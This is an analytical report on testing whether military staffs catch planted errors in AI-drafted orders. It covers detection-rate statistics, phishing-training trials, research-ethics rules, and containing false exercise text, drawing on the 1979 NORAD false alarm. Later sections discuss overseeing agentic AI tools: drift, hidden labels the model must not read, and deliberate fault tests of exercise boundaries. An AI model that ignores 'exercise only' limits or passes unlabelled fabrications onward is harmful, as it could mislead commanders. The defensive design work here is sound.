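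American guidance on testing AI covers users as well as software, but its main documents do not yet cover the models that write staff papers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests, which examine a system under realistic mission conditions. Testers have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it goes beyond its expected limits. They also have to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome, which is very close to what a planted-error exercise measures. However, the manual explicitly excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, even though testers have to plan for conditions that may cause hallucinations.

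For earlier tests, during development, there is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It summarises a framework from the department's AI office with 13 concepts for testing people and AI together. Among other things, testers should:

- find out whether users know the system's limitations
- measure users' awareness of the situation with something better than their own reports
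- measure workload in both normal and abnormal conditions
- measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance
- assess training on representative users, and avoid engineers, contractors and "golden" crews.

The guidebook also suggests evaluating users again after fielding, because people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks. It leaves the particular problems of testing generative AI to future releases.

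According to the guidebook, a user's trust is properly calibrated when their reliance on the system matches its performance. That aim is sensible, but testers could easily measure it badly. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, five of them false. An officer who accepts 95 and rejects five seems to rely on the model as much as its performance warrants. But the five rejected outputs may all have been sound, in which case the officer accepted every false one. Testers can see the difference only if they know which outputs are false, and planting the errors gives them that knowledge.

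Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has concentrated on equipment performance and neglected how equipment fits in with its operators. The British Ministry of Defence's general guidance, *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (updated January 2026), defines testing as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about systems' behaviour and performance. The ministry wants to know how equipment performs under "operationally-representative conditions". For a tool that drafts orders, those conditions surely include a tired officer who has to read the draft, so a test of the model alone would not be representative.

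Public promises of oversight make this evidence more important. Richard and colleagues point to Agent Network, an American programme launched in June 2026, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. Its announcement included a promise of rigorous testing and oversight. A planted-error exercise could provide some of the evidence for the promised oversight, if the participants are the kind of commanders and staffs who will use the system.

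### The detection rate as a pass mark

An armed force might require a staff to catch 80 per cent of planted fabrications before using a model to draft orders. With 20 fabrications, the staff would need to catch at least 16. Even if the 20 results are independent, a staff whose long-run rate is exactly 80 per cent would fail 37 per cent of the time, and one whose rate is only 70 per cent would pass 24 per cent of the time. A staff would have to catch all 20 to show with 95 per cent confidence that its long-run rate is above 80 per cent. A staff with a long-run rate of 90 per cent would do that only about one time in eight.

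In one of Hunter and colleagues' examples, medical students pass a reliance drill only if they identify and report every mistake. A student who catches 90 per cent of mistakes would pass a drill with one mistake 90 per cent of the time, but a drill with ten only 35 per cent of the time. This rule may work for telling students what to practise, but it can't be used to compare people or units unless everyone faces the same number of equally difficult mistakes.

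Units that need to pass will also look for ways to raise the score. The simplest is to flag anything doubtful, so a pass mark needs a limit on false alarms and on time spent checking. A unit could also bring in extra readers for the exercise, put its most experienced officers on duty, or tell everyone what kinds of fabrication the last unit received. A unit that helps write the fabrications can choose ones its officers will easily catch. Officers may also avoid the monitored tool. Hunter and colleagues warn that people could get round reliance drills by using other AI systems from the internet, where nobody plants errors or keeps a log. The score would then measure how well officers check a tool they hardly use.

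Evaluators can prevent some of these problems. A team from outside the unit can write new fabrications for every exercise and keep them secret until the debrief. The Department of Defense's manual already requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from a system's developers, for much the same reason. Evaluators can also compare the exercise roster with an ordinary week's, check whether the staff used the tool as much as usual, and choose the date at short notice.

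But a unit can improve its score honestly and still be no safer. If officers learn to verify every grid reference because errors there are easy to plant and score, they will have less time to ask whether a conclusion makes sense. The American think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of an AI system's performance may not track its performance in operations, and supports revising the measures as testers learn more. The same caution applies to a staff's detection rate. Evaluators could audit ordinary work to see whether units with high scores also let fewer unplanted errors into their orders. If those units don't, the armed force should change the test before it rewards anyone for passing.

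A low score is more useful than a high one for deciding who may use a model. If a staff misses 12 of 20 fabrications that it had the time and documents to check, its commander has good reason to limit what the model drafts, even if some were unusually hard to spot. If the staff catches 18, the commander still has to consider whether the fabrications were too easy.

### When the model changes

A detection rate can go out of date when the model is updated, even if the staff stay the same. Suppose officers catch 90 per cent of wrong numbers and 30 per cent of unsupported inferences. If four in five of a model's errors are wrong numbers, the staff will catch 78 per cent of its errors. An update might make the model much better with numbers, so that four in five of its remaining errors are unsupported inferences. The same staff, working just as carefully, will now catch 42 per cent. The update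 may still be an improvement, since the model may make far fewer errors in total, but the old result no longer shows what share of them the staff will catch. Officers who hear that the new model makes fewer errors may also check it less.

Evaluators don't need to repeat the whole exercise after each model update. They can give the old and new versions the same few hundred requests, have specialists sort the errors by kind, and recalculate the detection rate with the new version's mix, as in the example. The result is only a rough guide, because an unsupported inference from the new model may be more convincing than one from the old. If the mix has changed a lot, or the new errors look harder to spot, the headquarters needs a new exercise with new fabrications.

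A system may change after a test without anyone noticing. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to support new evaluations when a system's effectiveness changes, whether through a deliberate update or through drift. Richard and colleagues point out that an agentic system can behave differently even when the model version stays the same, because somebody has edited its instructions, connected a new tool or let its memory fill up. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains the picture of a battle across several watches and passes on its own inferences along with the observations behind them, and the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. Because the software version hasn't changed since the test, the usual procedures don't prompt another test.

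They discuss several ways to catch such changes. One is to keep a frozen copy of the system that passed, run a sample of current requests through both versions, and compare the answers. Another is to agree beforehand which changes are small enough to make without a new test. They also propose that evidence should expire under defined conditions and that somebody should be responsible for whatever remains uncertain. A headquarters could apply this to a detection rate by recording the model version, the instructions, the connected files, the names of the people on shift, and a date after which the result lapses. The names matter because officers change posts every few years, and a staff that has lost its best engineer may no longer catch the errors he used to find.

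## Do repeated tests make people better at catching errors?

The best field evidence suggests that people who get training after failing a test do only slightly better on later tests, and sometimes worse. This evidence comes from simulated phishing, in which organisations send their own employees fake scam emails. In a trial at an American hospital system, trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than an untrained group. In a trial at a large company, the trained group failed more often.

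Feedback during an exercise makes officers check harder for the rest of it. To measure improvement, exercise control should wait until the first exercise ends to give feedback, then test the staff again later. Even then, a higher second score may only mean that the new fabrications were easier or that everyone now expected a test. Evaluators need to compare the staff with similar staffs that took both tests without feedback in between.

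### How a phishing campaign works

Phishing emails trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. In a simulated campaign, a security team sends employees a harmless imitation, such as a parcel notice or a new holiday policy. Software records who clicks the link and sometimes who then enters a password. Anyone who clicks usually sees a web page explaining that the email was a test and how they could have recognised it. Security specialists call this embedded training. The team repeats the test every month or so with a different email, and many organisations add a button for reporting suspicious messages.

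An employee can pass a phishing test without noticing anything suspicious, by not opening the email. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed campaigns at a large university, where staff opened only about 35 per cent of the fake emails for which the software tracked opening. People can also delete a doubtful email with little consequence, whereas a staff officer usually needs the summary that contains the error. Catching an error in a staff exercise is therefore more like reporting a suspicious email than like not clicking on it.

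### Two large randomised trials

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study of 14,733 employees at a logistics, finance, transport and IT company. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. The company randomly chose half the employees to see a training page whenever they fell for one.

The half with training clicked on about 6.1 per cent of the emails (3,593 clicks), and the half without it on about 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks). The trained half also took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 compared with 2,155). In a survey after the trial, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that this false sense of security may have made people less careful. The explanation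 is plausible, but it rests on a survey that only 151 of the 1,000 employees approached answered in full.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training pages that were static or interactive, and general or specific to the email.

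The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for the choice of email and other factors, their odds of failing were 9.5 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 5 to 14 per cent). The choice of email made far more difference, with fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicking on a fake Outlook password notice and 31 per cent clicking on a fake vacation policy.

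The average of 1.7 points understates training's effect on those who received it, because it includes employees in the trained groups who had not yet failed a test and so had never seen a training page. The share who had failed at least once rose steadily from 10 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent after the eighth. If about 30 per cent had seen a page by the time a typical email arrived, and the whole benefit went to them, training lowered their failure rate by five or six percentage points. A headquarters that debriefs everyone, including officers who caught the errors, would avoid this dilution.

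Many employees also ignored the training. They closed the page immediately in 37 to 51 per cent of sessions, depending on the type of page, and completed only 24 per cent of sessions. People who completed interactive training had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than people who received it but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think some of this benefit may be real, because people who completed a static page showed no improvement of this kind. But employees had to answer every question to complete the interactive version, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

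### Results more favourable to training

Making the training compulsory might help if the problem is that people skip it. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, studied more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter.

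There was no untrained group, so the drop might have other causes. The emails varied greatly in difficulty, with failure rates from 0 to 36 per cent, and different groups received different ones. About 70 per cent of employees who failed once never failed again, which Tóth and colleagues also credit to the training. But in the trial by Lain and colleagues, 69 per cent of those who clicked once never clicked again, although half of the participants got no training and the trained half had more repeat clickers. Most people who fail one test will pass the next few even without training, because they pass most tests.

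Ho and colleagues describe other favourable results, many of them from laboratories, where volunteers often spent several minutes on the training. Siadati and colleagues also found a benefit in a company with 19,000 employees, but they estimated it with a statistical model, without a randomised control group. A later, smaller trial by Lain and others found that training slightly reduced failures, but people who received it did no better than those who were only emailed a warning about the consequences of failing again. The reminder may therefore have helped more than the lesson.

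The hospital and company trials are good reason to doubt that a page of advice after each miss will make headquarters staff much better at catching errors. They are weaker evidence against a debrief in which officers have to find the source that disproves the error.

### Do planted errors keep people alert?

The best argument for repeated testing is that ordinary work gives people little feedback on what they miss. An officer who passes on a false fuel figure may never find out, especially if the convoy had fuel to spare. If the error was planted, someone can show the officer the miss soon afterwards, as happens with airport screeners. Planting errors also makes them more common, which helped people find rare targets in the visual search experiments by Becker and colleagues.

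The two phishing trials can't show whether tests alone keep people alert, because their untrained groups also received the fake emails. They compare tests followed by training with tests alone. To isolate the effect of testing, researchers would need another group that received no fake emails until a final test.

There is some evidence that people stay willing to report. Employees in the company trial kept using the report button for 15 months without signs of fatigue. Those who received confirmation that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of confirmation, because everyone in the confirmed group had reported at least one malicious or fake email, while the other group included people who had only ever reported harmless ones, often just once.

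Any benefit of training may also fade quickly. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their earlier level within four or five months, and in one study within a month. At the hospitals, employees who had recently completed their required annual security course failed as many phishing tests as those who had taken it long before. The course may never have helped, or its benefit may have disappeared almost immediately. A lasting benefit would produce the same pattern, but the quiz results make this unlikely.

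People can also learn to recognise the test instead of the danger. In the company trial, some employees saw a warning above each fake email. They clicked about a third as often as employees without warnings, a much larger difference than training made. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, and Lain and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have learned to associate the warnings with tests.

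Hydari and colleagues found that people may not learn to avoid a trick even after it has just fooled them. They analysed 17 fake-email campaigns involving 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

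In the model that gives the higher figure, the increase was about 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11 points when it used exactly the same ones. Some people may just be especially susceptible to urgent messages, which would produce much the same pattern even if the earlier click had no effect. Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Pages that discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts attackers exploit, and urged people to report suspicious emails, seemed to almost eliminate the increase. With only 17 campaigns, though, something else about the emails that led to those pages could explain the result.

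The remaining danger is that people become so suspicious that they reject correct information. Employees in the company trial and others with the report button reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the test, of which 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. The trial does not show whether the tests caused these false alarms. The company could tolerate them because software sorted the reports and left people to decide only 689 cases, but a headquarters has no such filter for doubts about a fuel estimate.

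### The proposed trial with medical students

Hunter and colleagues outline an experiment that could measure over-correction with AI advice. At least 150 medical students would have an hour to answer between 50 and 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups:

1. Students in the control group answer without AI.
2. Students in the AI group receive advice that a model generated beforehand. It may sometimes be wrong because the model lacks information that the students have.
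3. Students in the drill group receive the same advice, except that the researchers make it wrong for one or two questions that don't count towards the score. They then tell the students how they did on those questions, and the students continue with the test.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers could count, for each group with AI, the questions on which the control group does better. If the count is lower for the drill group than for the AI group, the drill has probably reduced over-reliance. This measure is crude because, with about 50 students per group, the control group will do slightly better on many questions by chance. The researchers would learn more by comparing how often the AI and drill groups follow the model's wrong answers.

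The researchers would also compare the total scores of the AI group and the drill group. A lower total in the drill group could mean that its students had started to reject good advice, but this could also happen without lowering the total. Suppose the model is right on 50 of 60 questions. Students in the AI group might correctly answer 45 of those 50, plus three of the ten on which the model is wrong. Students in the drill group might correctly answer 42 of the 50 and six of the ten. Both groups score 48, although the drill has made students better at rejecting wrong advice and worse at accepting right advice. The researchers should therefore score the two kinds of question separately. They should also stop the clock during feedback, or the drill group will have less time for the test.

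Hunter and colleagues mention a possible fourth group that would see the altered answers but get no feedback. If this group improved as much as the drill group, encountering wrong advice would be enough to produce the improvement. If only the drill group improved, the feedback would explain it. Either result would help a headquarters decide whether to interrupt an exercise after each miss.

The trial would take only an hour, so it couldn't show whether any benefit lasts until the next month. Hunter and colleagues present the design without results, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the trial since.

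### How a headquarters could tell whether its staff improved

Evaluators need to test staffs again after a delay, use kinds of fabrication that the training did not cover, and count false alarms each time. Suppose several staffs take a first test, and a randomly chosen half of them then practise finding wrong numbers. The results might look like this invented example:

| | First test | One week after training | Six months after training |
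|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers caught, trained staffs | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong numbers caught, untrained staffs | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Omissions caught, trained staffs | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Omissions caught, untrained staffs | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True statements flagged, trained staffs | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| True statements flagged, untrained staffs | 5% | 5% | 5% |

After a week, the trained staffs catch 25 percentage points more of the wrong numbers than the untrained ones, but after six months the gap is only five points. The trained staffs never get better at noticing omissions, and for a while they flag more than twice as many true statements. An evaluator who looked only at the 80 per cent figure would greatly overestimate how well the training worked.

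The fabrications in each test should be new but equally difficult. Designers can prepare three sets and randomise the order for each staff, so that an easy set doesn't inflate the scores on one date. Evaluators should give no feedback after the one-week test, because it would act as a second round of training before the six-month test. They also need to record who was on duty for each test. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, new employees made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. A headquarters that replaces a third of its officers each summer could score lower even if everyone who stayed had improved.

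A single headquarters has no untrained staff for comparison, but it can train its officers on some kinds of fabrication and not others. For example, it might randomly select wrong numbers and invented sources for practice, and leave out wrong places and misattributed actions. If officers later improve equally on all four, they may have learned a general habit of checking, or the second test may have been easier. If they improve only on the two they practised, they have probably learned which errors this exercise team tends to plant.

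## What harm can the deception do, and how is it prevented?

A planted error can harm the officers it deceives, and it can do far more harm if someone acts on it outside the exercise. Telling staff beforehand that exercise control may plant errors, without saying where, removes most of the ethical objection. Keeping the false text contained is harder, because people and programs drop its labels when they copy and summarise it. In 1979, a simulated missile attack got from a test into the American warning system, and ten fighters took off.

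### The argument for deceiving a staff

The argument for deception is that people check differently when they know where the errors are, that lives depend on how they normally check, and that no honest method would reveal their normal behavior.

The first premise is true, since an officer who is told that the fuel figure is false has nothing left to detect. But it only justifies keeping the locations of the errors secret, which control can do while telling the staff that AI outputs may contain planted errors. The false figure may still mislead an officer who has had this notice, but he knows that could happen, and nobody has lied to him about what kind of event he is in. The drawback is that the notice may make the staff check somewhat harder than usual.

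The 2026 ship report supports the second premise, because aircraft were reportedly in the air before anyone found the mistake. Still, deceiving the officers protects nobody if the commander will keep using the model in the same way whatever they score. Before the exercise, the commander should write down what will change if the staff do badly, such as adding a second reader for every document that names a target.

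The third premise is the weakest. Specialists can audit ordinary outputs and count the errors that got through, without deceiving anyone. Evaluators can also log how often officers open the sources behind an AI summary. If officers open them for three summaries out of 100, the headquarters already knows that most summaries go unchecked. An exercise with full notice also avoids deception.

These honest methods fall short when the model makes too few errors to test the staff's checking, and an officer who opens a source may still miss the contradiction. A headquarters that has tried them first is justified in planting errors to measure what they miss. Giving the staff no notice at all requires the further argument that general notice would spoil the result, and there is little evidence that it would.

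### When an exercise becomes research on people

US rules treat an exercise as research if it is designed to produce generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies beyond the participants. Testing and evaluation done for that purpose also count. The definition is in 32 CFR 219, the Defense Department's version of the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in federal research.

A colonel who plants errors to find out what his own staff need to practise is probably running a training event. If he instead joins a university team studying whether time pressure makes brigade staffs miss more errors, the same two-day exercise is research, and the officers are human subjects because the team intervenes in their work and analyses how they respond. Publication doesn't settle whether an exercise is research, since armies publish accounts of training and some researchers never publish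 their studies.

The rule doesn't cover operational activities that an agency has authorised in support of defence missions, so a headquarters might be tempted to avoid review by describing a study as training or an operational test. The officers would face the same deception either way, so somebody independent should review the plan even when the law doesn't require it.

If the exercise is research, more rules apply. According to Michigan State University's human research oversight office (MSU HRPP), all research on people that the Defense Department conducts or supports must follow Part 219, and DoD Instruction 3216.02 adds further requirements. The department amended the instruction in July 2025, so designers should work from the current text.

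Normally an institutional review board, a committee independent of the researchers, must approve the study, and participants must give informed consent. Under Part 219, a board can let researchers withhold information if the study involves minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and doesn't harm the participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain afterwards what they withheld.

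A separate law, Section 980 of Title 10 of the US Code, is stricter. It forbids the department to pay for research on a human being as an experimental subject unless that person has given informed consent in advance, and it allows a waiver only for certain medical research. A planted-error study probably falls under this law, because it aims to find out how an intervention affects people. A study with no notice would therefore be difficult to approve, but officers who receive general notice can agree in advance to take part in an event where some documents will be false.

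Part 219 uses the same idea in an exemption for brief, harmless studies of adults' behaviour. A study that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed beforehand to be misled. Two days of shift work under pressure may not count as brief and harmless, so designers shouldn't rely on the exemption without asking whether it applies.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own research ethics committee, MODREC, which reviews research on people that the ministry conducts or sponsors. A ministry rule book, JSP 536, sets out the procedure. British designers also need to establish early whether they are training a staff or studying one, and should put that question to the committee before they recruit anyone.

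Psychologists on the design team also have duties under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which allows deception only if a study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. The code forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

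When several brigades take the same test over several months, it is better to debrief each one at the end of its own exercise and ask its officers to keep the fabrications to themselves. Some will talk, so the designers need spare fabrications. Telling nobody until the last brigade has finished could still fall within the code's outer limit, but the first brigade would then spend months not knowing that some of what it read was false.

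### Rank, careers and trust

A captain can't freely refuse a request from a colonel. The Pentagon's instruction therefore bars superiors from influencing their subordinates' decisions about whether to take part in research, and from being in the room when researchers recruit those subordinates. An exercise is usually compulsory, but officers can still choose whether researchers may use their data. Someone outside the chain of command should ask them, and shouldn't tell the commander which officers refused.

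Withdrawing one officer's data from a staff exercise is difficult because officers often catch errors together. If an engineer doubted a load limit and a logistics officer looked it up, the record of the catch belongs to both. Researchers can remove the engineer's messages and file logs and keep only the fact that the staff caught the error. Even that fact may identify the engineer if the headquarters has only one. Designers should explain before the exercise what data they can and can't remove.

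Scores should stay out of personnel files. An officer who reads five fabrications and catches three has a detection rate of 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 23 to 88 per cent, which is too wide for a promotion board to use in choosing between two majors. Keeping scores out of the files also helps meet the psychologists' code, which allows studies of organisational effectiveness without informed consent only if they pose no risk to anyone's employability and protect confidentiality.

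Hunter and colleagues propose individual warnings and courses after a reliance drill. These suit a training programme in which everyone knows that an instructor will see the results, but in a study they would break a promise of confidentiality. A headquarters should therefore tell staff before they start who will see individual results and how it will treat serious misconduct, such as signing for a check that, according to the logs, nobody made.

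The debrief has to correct false beliefs as well as explain the method. An officer who spent two days planning with a false load limit of 70 tonnes may remember the number but forget that it was false. Each cell should get a list that shows each false statement beside the correct one. If an officer missed an error and this led to simulated deaths, for example because artillery fired on a village that a false report had described as empty, an instructor should talk to that officer privately before the answer key is shown on a screen.

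Officers may also come away distrusting the tool for errors it didn't make. The debrief can prevent this by separating the 12 errors that control planted from those that specialists found in the model's unscripted answers. If specialists found three errors in 60 unscripted answers, the officers should hear that figure, because it is a better guide to the tool's reliability than the planted errors are.

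Damage to trust in superiors is harder to repair. Suppose a chief of staff knows that an ammunition figure is false and lets a major brief it to the general in front of 40 people. The major may remember the embarrassment longer than the lesson. To prevent this, control can send the correction before the briefing, or the general can agree not to criticise anyone for a planted error. Hunter and colleagues warn more generally that people may become anxious at work if someone could trick them at any moment, and recommend monitoring morale. Restricting planted errors to declared exercise dates would help, because officers would know that nobody is secretly altering their tool at other times.

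One reply to these concerns is that soldiers already accept surprise in training. Instructors ambush them, wake them for unannounced alerts and send them false radio messages, and few people call this unethical. The reply has some merit, because a false number in a summary is mild by comparison and an exercise that never misled anyone would be poor preparation for war.

Soldiers expect deception from the opposing force in an exercise, because it plays the enemy, but not from a tool their own headquarters told them to use. They have accepted surprise as part of training, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to become research subjects or to have their mistakes used in a decision about buying software. A headquarters may also include civilians, contractors and allied officers who never accepted even the surprise. And soldiers put up with many things because they can't refuse, so their tolerance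 is weak evidence of consent.

### How a simulated attack reached the real warning system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass missile attack on North America. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum, forwarded a report that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that a test attack scenario had accidentally entered the live warning display at NORAD's operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

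The operations staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one. Officers at other command posts noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and launch-detection satellites that should have picked them up showed nothing. An emergency conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was false. No American nuclear force went on higher alert.

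Other forces did react. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to the declassified documents, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president or the defence secretary. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, because software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow moved into the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he still didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

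NORAD officers had seen the danger of testing on these computers and recommended a separate, isolated one for tests, but the request was refused for lack of money. As an immediate remedy, Brown prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, called the failure preventable and described a new facility in Colorado Springs where NORAD could test software away from the operational system. In testimony four years later, GAO put the cost of fixing both the test arrangements and a faulty chip that had caused later false alarms at over $16 million.

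Those later alarms, in June 1980, began with a harmless test message. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some zeros with twos. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's own officers saw no sign of an attack, because they had no display of the messages NORAD was sending.

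NORAD then changed the line check's format so that it contained no missile numbers. Any message that did contain them now set off an alert in NORAD's own command post, and a new display showed outgoing messages.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the closest documented parallel to planted text escaping from an exercise, although they came from equipment tests and nobody was trying to fool the operators. The operators recovered quickly because they had evidence that didn't depend on the false display. A staff may lack that protection if its intelligence summary, plan and briefing slides all come from one AI output.

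### A fake email that reached thousands

In early 2014, a US Army command tested its people with a fake email from the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement savings plan for federal employees. The email went to fewer than 100 people and urged them to log in to their accounts, Lisa Rein reported in the *Washington Post* that March. The warning was believable partly because the plan had suffered a real data breach two years earlier.

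Recipients forwarded the test email to friends and colleagues, and it reached thousands of people at the Defense Department, the FBI, the Labor Department and elsewhere. Many of them contacted the retirement plan, whose staff knew nothing about the test. The Pentagon took nearly three weeks to trace the email to the command that had sent it.

The email spread because people tried to help each other, and a planted fabrication can spread for the same reason. An officer who believes that a bridge can carry 70 tonnes will tell the transport unit. One who doubts the figure may send it to an engineer outside the exercise to check. Both officers would be doing their jobs, but either would carry the false text out of the exercise. Sending the text to only a few people therefore doesn't prevent it from spreading.

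The test also used an organisation's name without its agreement, and that organisation had to answer the calls. Designers of a staff exercise should avoid attributing made-up information to a real hospital, embassy or allied headquarters unless that organisation knows. They should also give its duty officer a number to call, so that an outsider who receives a strange report can learn within minutes that it came from an exercise.

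### When AI tools remove the label

Military exercises usually mark their messages as exercise traffic. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an analysis from October 2026, argues that AI tools can make these labels disappear. It describes a hypothetical chain that starts with a fictional missile strike in an exercise:

1. One AI assistant summarises the strike.
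2. A second turns the summary into a staff briefing.
3. A third finds the briefing while looking for background and recommends an urgent response.

A report of an invented event can lose its exercise label as it is passed on. An officer might then receive three consistent documents, all based on that event, and mistake them for three separate confirmations. Human approval at the end doesn't help if nobody asks where the first report came from.

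According to the analysis, no breach of this kind was reported in two recent exercises, a US Army planning experiment with British and Polish partners and NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026. Nobody has yet documented this danger, but it is plausible because summaries drop what seems unimportant, and that usually includes a word in the header of every page.

Planted fabrications carry an extra risk because they are false even within the exercise. Someone who later finds an exercise report can see from its label that an enemy brigade is fictional, but not that the report gives a false load limit for an existing bridge or a false fuel consumption for the army's own trucks. A planner might reuse such a figure years later, knowing that it came from an exercise but assuming that the technical data were sound. Designers can avoid this by planting errors about fictional places and events, and by leaving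 real maps, medical doses and equipment manuals unaltered.

### Keeping false text inside the exercise

The surest protection is a network with no connection to live systems. Judging by NORAD's experience, the separation should be physical where possible, because people can forget a rule against connecting two computers. The exercise staff should work on a copy of the AI tool and its files, using accounts that have no access to real systems or data.

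Complete isolation isn't always possible. Eurasia Review notes that live exercises legitimately use real aircraft, ships and communications. It recommends giving AI tools access for a specific purpose, with a named authority and an expiry time. A training tool might be allowed to read a real unit's position until 1800 on Friday, but never to send the unit an order. Separate software has to enforce this limit, because a model can misread or fail to follow an "exercise only" instruction.

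#### Labels that survive copying

A planted fabrication needs a lasting label that officers cannot see, because a visible one would show them where the error is. The label can go in the file's hidden data, where a filter reads it and stops the file from leaving the exercise network. This follows the logic of NORAD's new message format, which let the equipment recognise a test message instead of relying on the message's contents to be harmless. The model that the staff use must not be able to read the label, or an officer could ask the model which documents are false.

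Hidden data disappears when somebody copies a sentence into a chat or reads it out over the radio. Two further measures can catch some of these copies. The gateway that delivers the model's answers can copy the label to any new document based on a labelled one, and designers can choose false details that are easy to search for. If the false ammunition summary in the two-day example gave 412 shells instead of 400, control could search for "412" everywhere. The search would miss a slide that said "about 400", so someone should also check the main products by hand.

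#### A register of what control has planted

Control needs a register that follows each fabrication from its release to its removal. The answer key lists what is false, and the register adds where the false statement went. An entry for the ammunition summary might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| False statement | The convoy brought 412 shells |
| True statement | It brought 140, according to the delivery note |
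| Released | Day 2, 0915, to the logistics cell |
| Known copies | Draft fire plan, artillery chat, one briefing slide |
| Corrected | Day 2, 1030, by a routine report from the artillery |
| Removed | Day 3, 1700, after a second search found no copies |

At least two people on every shift should be able to open the register, because if only one person knows what is false, that person may be asleep when a copy turns up somewhere unexpected. With such a register, the Army could have identified its retirement-plan email in minutes.

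#### A signal to stop

Anyone in the exercise should be able to stop it for a real emergency. Most armed forces already have words for this. British soldiers, for example, say "no duff" to show that a message about a casualty is real. Staff who know that control plants errors especially need such a signal, because they may dismiss a true and alarming report as another plant. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry in 1980, when they asked whether officers busy tracing false data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

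Control also needs a quieter way to withdraw a single fabrication without ending the exercise. It should withdraw the false statement whenever a copy reaches someone outside the exercise, or when somebody is about to use it for anything real, such as sending a truck across an actual bridge. The correction should give the true fact first and the explanation later. Hunter and colleagues say the acceptable level of realism depends on how confident the organisers are that they can end a drill before it does serious harm. Designers can test that confidence in a rehearsal by releasing a harmless false statement and timing how long control takes to find and correct every copy.

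#### Clearing files and model memory

A planted error can survive after the original document is deleted. A headquarters' AI tool may search an index that stores passages separately from their source files, and it may retain earlier conversations. Other people may have saved its summaries under new names, and backups can restore the deleted material a month later.

The simplest solution is to save a copy of the whole system before the exercise and restore it afterwards. Evaluators can keep the logs they need in a closed store that no AI tool searches. If the headquarters wants to keep some of the staff's work, specialists have to check each document against the register. Control should then test the clean-up by asking the tool questions it would get wrong if any fabrications remained, such as how many shells the convoy brought on the second day.

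Text is much harder to remove once a new model has been trained on it, because no single file holds it. Before the exercise, the headquarters should make sure that neither the supplier nor its own technicians will train a model on the exercise conversations.

#### Trying to break the barriers

Eurasia Review proposes using deliberate faults to test the boundary between exercise and operations. Testers would remove an exercise label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected live service. They would record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether other programs kept running after the first one stopped, and how quickly people regained control. The tests should take place before the staff arrive and use text that would do no harm if it got through.

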